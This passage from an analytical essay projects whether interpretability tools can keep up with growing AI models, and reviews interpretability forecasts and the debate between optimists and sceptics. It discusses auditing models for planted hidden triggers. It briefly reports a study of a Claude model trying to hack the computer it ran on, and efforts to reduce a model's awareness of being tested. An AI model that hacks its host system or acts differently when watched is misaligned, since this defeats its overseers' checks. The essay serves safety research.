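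The early-expiry conditions matter more than the date. Even if the model stays fixed, by June 5 people may have found new ways to use it, and researchers may have found new ways the tools fail. If the tools miss a planted trigger in January, the claim should lapse then. Setting an end date also forces the developer to plan the next analysis. To satisfy Feakins and colleagues, the claim would have to be one entry in a record that starts before training and continues until the developer withdraws the model.

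### The risk of false precision

Numbers can make a weak case look rigorous. A bound of 1% on the miss rate at 95% confidence holds only if the flaws are independent and resemble the planted ones, and readers may overlook this condition. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that turn into bureaucratic exercises, and a table of margins could easily become one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Developers also choose which flaws to plant, so a company under commercial pressure could reach 299 successes by choosing easy ones.

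The objection rules out combining the four margins into a single score, but it doesn't justify leaving the numbers out. "Unlikely" might mean 5% to one reader and 30% to another, and nobody can show afterwards that it was wrong. If a developer reports running 59 trials, critics know exactly what it did and can ask for harder trials. Some of the figures are also more reliable than others. The number of trials is measured, while the cost margin depends on an uncertain scaling exponent and the time margin on a guess about when better tools will arrive. A developer should publish those two margins as ranges, and if a range includes zero, the safety case should not depend on that margin.

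## Projecting the margin under different assumptions

The cost margin compares the analysis a developer can afford with the analysis its models need. The growth rates and exponents gathered so far are enough to project it a few years ahead. This projection is only an illustration, because it uses the compute for training sparse autoencoders as a proxy for the whole cost of interpretability.

In the base case, training compute T grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI still gave on November 5. The number of parameters N grows as the square root of that, or 2.2-fold a year. The developer spends a fixed share of its training compute on interpretability, so the budget and hardware terms merge into g_T, the growth rate of training compute (2.32 doublings a year). Leaving out better methods and automation for now, the yearly change in the margin is

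ΔM = g_T · (1 − α/2)

The break-even exponent is therefore 2, however fast compute grows.

As before, let the size of the dictionary a model needs grow as N^s. Training a dictionary of n latents takes compute proportional to n^1.65 times the model's width, and width and number of layers each grow as N^(1/3). α is therefore 1.65s + 1/3 if analysts study one layer and 1.65s + 2/3 if they study every layer.

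### Five years of growth

| Analysis | s | α | Change in margin per year | Capacity relative to work after five years | Yearly gain in methods needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on a fixed amount of text | none | 1.00 | +1.16 bits | 56 times higher | none |
| Dictionaries for all layers | 0.5 | 1.49 | +0.59 bits | 7.7 times higher | none |
| Dictionary for one layer | 1 | 1.98 | +0.02 bits | about the same | none |
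| Dictionaries for all layers | 1 | 2.32 | −0.37 bits | 3.6 times lower | 1.3-fold |
| All layers, Qwen estimate | 1.4 | 2.98 | −1.13 bits | 51 times lower | 2.2-fold |
| Dictionaries for all layers | 1.5 | 3.14 | −1.33 bits | about 100 times lower | 2.5-fold |

For all layers, the margin shrinks if s exceeds 0.81. The only estimate of s from real models is 1.4, derived from three Qwen models. This estimate is very rough, and the true value could be half that, in which case the margin would not shrink.

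The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has 80 layers, and training a dictionary of 16 million latents for every layer takes a total of about 85% as much compute as training the model. After five years at the base rates, its successor has 5.6 trillion parameters and about 300 layers. If s is 1, each layer needs 890 million latents, and training the full set of dictionaries takes three times as much compute as training the successor. A dictionary for a single layer still takes about 1% as much compute as training the model.

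These figures also give today's margin. If the developer sets aside 10% of its training compute, the margin is +3.2 bits for one layer and −3.1 bits for all of them. On these assumptions, that is already too little compute to analyze every layer, and five years of growth lower the margin for the full analysis only to −4.9 bits.

The exponent of 1.65 may be too low for dictionaries this large. It assumes that the number of training tokens grows as n^0.65, which Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4 (for GPT-2 small the exponent was about 0.6). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that, for Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the best number of features also rose somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps, though this may change at higher budgets. Under this law, each latent in the example would get about 600 training tokens after five years, down from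 2,500 today. If tokens had to grow in proportion to latents instead, the yearly loss for all layers at s = 1 would double to 0.77 bits.

### What better methods and automation would have to supply

There appears to be no published estimate of g_E, the growth rate of method efficiency, for interpretability. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better algorithms would halve the work of factoring every 18 months, which is 0.67 doublings of efficiency a year. If interpretability methods improved as fast, the all-layers case with s = 1 would gain 0.30 bits a year instead of losing 0.37. The Qwen case would still lose about half a bit a year.

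Some savings shrink as the work grows. Koriagin and colleagues reused activations to cut storage by a factor of 32 to 64 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents, but by a factor of only 4 to 8 for one of 128,000 with the same training budget. In their fitted law, the number of useful repetitions falls roughly as the square root of dictionary size. Reuse also saves almost no compute in the all-layers example, because running the model accounts for less than 1% of the total.

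Automation can't be added to these figures, because it replaces labour and the table counts only compute, so labour needs a separate margin. At s = 1, the number of latents across all layers doubles 1.55 times a year. The rough estimate from OpenAI's agents was that automation adds 0.75 doublings a year to what people can get done. If people had to check a fixed fraction of the latents, the team would need to grow by about 74% a year to keep up. If a random sample of fixed size were enough, the labour wouldn't grow, but such a sample is almost useless for finding one mislabelled trigger.

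AI could help more by speeding up research into methods. METR thinks AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI also doubled a g_E of 0.67, it would rise to 1.33, which is just enough to balance even the last row of the table. The 0.67 and the doubling are both borrowed from other fields, so this is only a reason not to treat the last row as a prediction.

### Which inputs move the answer

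The next table changes one input at a time from the all-layers case with s = 1, which loses 1.8 bits in five years. The range for compute growth is Epoch AI's 90% interval, and the other ranges are judgements.

| Input | Range | Change in margin after five years | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary growth, s | 0.5 to 1.5 | +3.0 to −6.6 bits | 9.6 bits |
| Growth in parameters, with compute growth unchanged | 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold a year | +2.7 to −1.8 bits | 4.6 bits |
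| Method efficiency | 0.67 doublings a year to none | +1.5 to −1.8 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Training tokens per dictionary | n^0.65 to n | −1.8 to −3.9 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Interpretability's share of compute | doubles to halves over five years | −0.8 to −2.8 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Layers analysed | one to all | +0.1 to −1.8 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Growth in training compute | fourfold to sixfold a year | −1.6 to −2.0 bits | 0.5 bits |

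Growth in training compute barely affects the margin because it enlarges the budget along with the models, although it is the input outsiders measure best. Dictionary growth affects the margin most, but the evidence about it comes from three training runs on small models.

In the second row, models grow 1.7-fold a year while compute still grows fivefold. This raises the break-even exponent from 2 to 3, so compute growth is enough to cover the whole central range for α. But developers would then use the extra compute to train on more text or do more reinforcement learning, and a model trained for longer may hold more features per parameter. The larger s could cancel part of the gain.

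A slowdown in compute growth would help a little. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If runs stopped getting longer and developers didn't make up for it with more chips, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and methods in the all-layers case would need to improve by 22% a year instead of 29%. The same arithmetic applies to a deliberate slowdown, but slower scaling helps only if research on methods doesn't slow down with it.

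### New methods and unreadable models

Constant growth rates describe the field's recent history poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts how sparse autoencoders raised hopes in 2023. By 2024 and 2025 much of that hope had gone, because teams mapping the same model got different results and a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. A projection based on 2023 alone would therefore have been badly wrong by 2025. Newer methods, such as the Jacobian lens and models trained to put activations into words, have since revived the excitement.

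A method that did the same job with a tenth of the compute would immediately add 3.3 bits to the margin. That offsets nine years of losses at 0.37 bits a year, but only two and a half years at 1.33. The gain from a lower exponent grows over time. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have no dictionary, so s doesn't apply to them. Their networks grow with the subject model, so if the amount of training text they need stays constant, α is 1, and the margin after five years is 7.6 bits higher than in the all-layers case. If the text has to grow in proportion to N, α is 2 and the margin stays constant. Nobody seems to have measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither projection is much use unless the autoencoders' descriptions meet the assurance level.

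A change in how developers build models could be just as abrupt in the other direction. If a model passed activations through the same layers eight times and each pass needed its own dictionaries, the work would rise eightfold and the margin would fall by 3 bits, as much as in eight years of the all-layers case. It would be worse if present tools couldn't read the new design at all. W would then have no known value, and the developer would need replacement tools instead of a bigger margin, just as users of SIKE needed a replacement in 2022. Interpreters might at least know about the change in advance, since a developer knows its own design months before release.

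### Decomposition is only part of the job

This projection covers only the compute needed to keep the average reconstruction error constant. An assurance level concerns missed flaws, and nobody has shown how reconstruction error relates to them. In an extreme example from Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it would explain nothing.

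Measurements on real dictionaries show a smaller version of the same problem. When Koriagin and colleagues trained on more varied activations, reconstruction improved, but feature absorption got worse at two of the three dictionary sizes they tested. In feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one, so the general latent fails to activate in some cases where an analyst would expect it to.

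People can misjudge what a feature does even when its label is correct. Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic's study of occasions when Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active on those occasions. Suppressing them, which looked like a remedy, made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features in reasoning that held it back.

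So analysts could miss the Houston trigger even if the margin in the first table is positive, or find it even if the margin is negative. If detection gets harder faster than reconstruction does, all the rows are too optimistic.

### Forecasts with dates on them

Published forecasts of interpretability are mostly dates without a calculation behind them. The boldest comes from Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, recorded soon after Amodei set his 2027 target, Ho was asked when people would confidently understand the inside of a neural network. He answered that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", but added that this might take a new idea of what a model's basic units of computation are. He didn't define "all", so nobody will be able to score the forecast cleanly, and he has a commercial interest because Goodfire sells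 interpretability. Goodfire's written statement, *On Optimism for Interpretability*, is more careful. It calls the timeline uncertain and grants that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain.

AI researchers as a group expected much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. Of these, 912 answered a question about whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median answer was "unlikely" (a 10% to 40% chance), and only 20% of respondents gave it better than even odds. On a related question, the median answer was an even chance that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

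Neither question is directly about interpretability tools, since an auditor might be able to find a hidden flaw even in a model that gives its users poor explanations. According to the survey, its respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and answers to questions like these can shift a lot with the wording.

A few forecasts are precise enough to score. In December 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. In July 2023, when 12 of them had existing work, a user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, asked what share would have it by the start of 2025 in *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). The market price implied 23% in September 2024, and the question resolved at 14%, or 28 problems. Traders were too optimistic, but there were only eight of them. Although the title says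 "solved", the question counted any problem with some recorded work, so the result depends partly on how diligently people updated the list.

A much busier Manifold question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, closes at the end of this month. It asks whether anyone will have found something in a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, will judge it. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because early AI programs could represent such facts too. The Dallas diagram probably fails as well, since old programs could also look up a state and then its capital. In May 2026 traders put the chance at 26%. The question tests whether researchers have learned anything about the abilities that set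 language models apart from older software, which coverage figures don't measure.

The Manifold market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026. The wording doesn't make clear whether this is a probability or the share of the work done, and few people have traded on it. But it names a fixed model, which most forecasts don't.

One of the laboratories' goals has come due. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal of using interpretability to add signal beyond behavioural tests by October 1, and it retired the goal in October. Anthropic met the part about using the tools but didn't say in its update whether they added that signal. The published evidence on that is mixed.

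No dated goal for interpretability has replaced it. Anthropic's current Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) has targets for security, safeguards and policy, while the company reconsiders which alignment goals work best. In the roadmap, Anthropic also considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

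### Why optimists and sceptics disagree

Matching each argument to the part of the formula it affects clarifies much of the disagreement. Goodfire stresses that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations and can repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do. Potts makes a similar comparison. This advantage is real, but it is the same for large and small models, so it lowers W₀, the starting amount of work, and does not affect α.

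Goodfire's argument from structure bears directly on α. Its researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model of genomes, and others found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add by rotating it. If models generally converge on such compact representations, the number of things to explain may grow slowly and s could be small. However, a sparse autoencoder can waste latents on curved structures like a helix, so taking advantage of this compactness requires better tools.

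The remaining arguments for optimism concern resources. Goodfire's best guess was that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full-time, though Wiblin speaks of hundreds. From that small base, the field could grow faster than training compute for some years, and each doubling of its share adds one bit to the margin. Goodfire also expects automated agents to do much of the work. Ho points out that sparse autoencoders already run on a model with 671 billion parameters. This suggests that the engineering scales, but it doesn't show what resources are needed to meet a fixed standard. Ho plans to keep raising the percentage of a network that a reconstruction explains, but Gao and colleagues warn that a perfect score on this measure can be meaningless.

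Sceptics mostly doubt that any amount of this work will reach the standard. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) argues that years of effort have given no insight into AI behaviour because the approach rests on a flawed assumption. If so, the growth rates don't matter. But "no insight" was already too strong when the article appeared, because the Dallas experiments had been done by then. Tracing Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data is a further counterexample. There is better support for the weaker claim that internal tools often add little to simpler ones.

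In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for measuring research against concrete tasks instead of aiming at complete understanding. For example, when Anthropic wanted to reduce a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, simply steering its activations worked better than more complex methods. Potts responds to dismissals of interpretability by noting that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, but people also mocked many ideas that did turn out to be dead ends.

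One participant in the discussion of Smith's post on the same change of direction at Google DeepMind didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought many modest steps could still greatly reduce the risk. Someone with that aim can choose a lower assurance level, for which probes may be enough and the first row of the projection applies. The later rows apply if the aim is to rule out every hidden flaw, which may require a method that doesn't exist yet.
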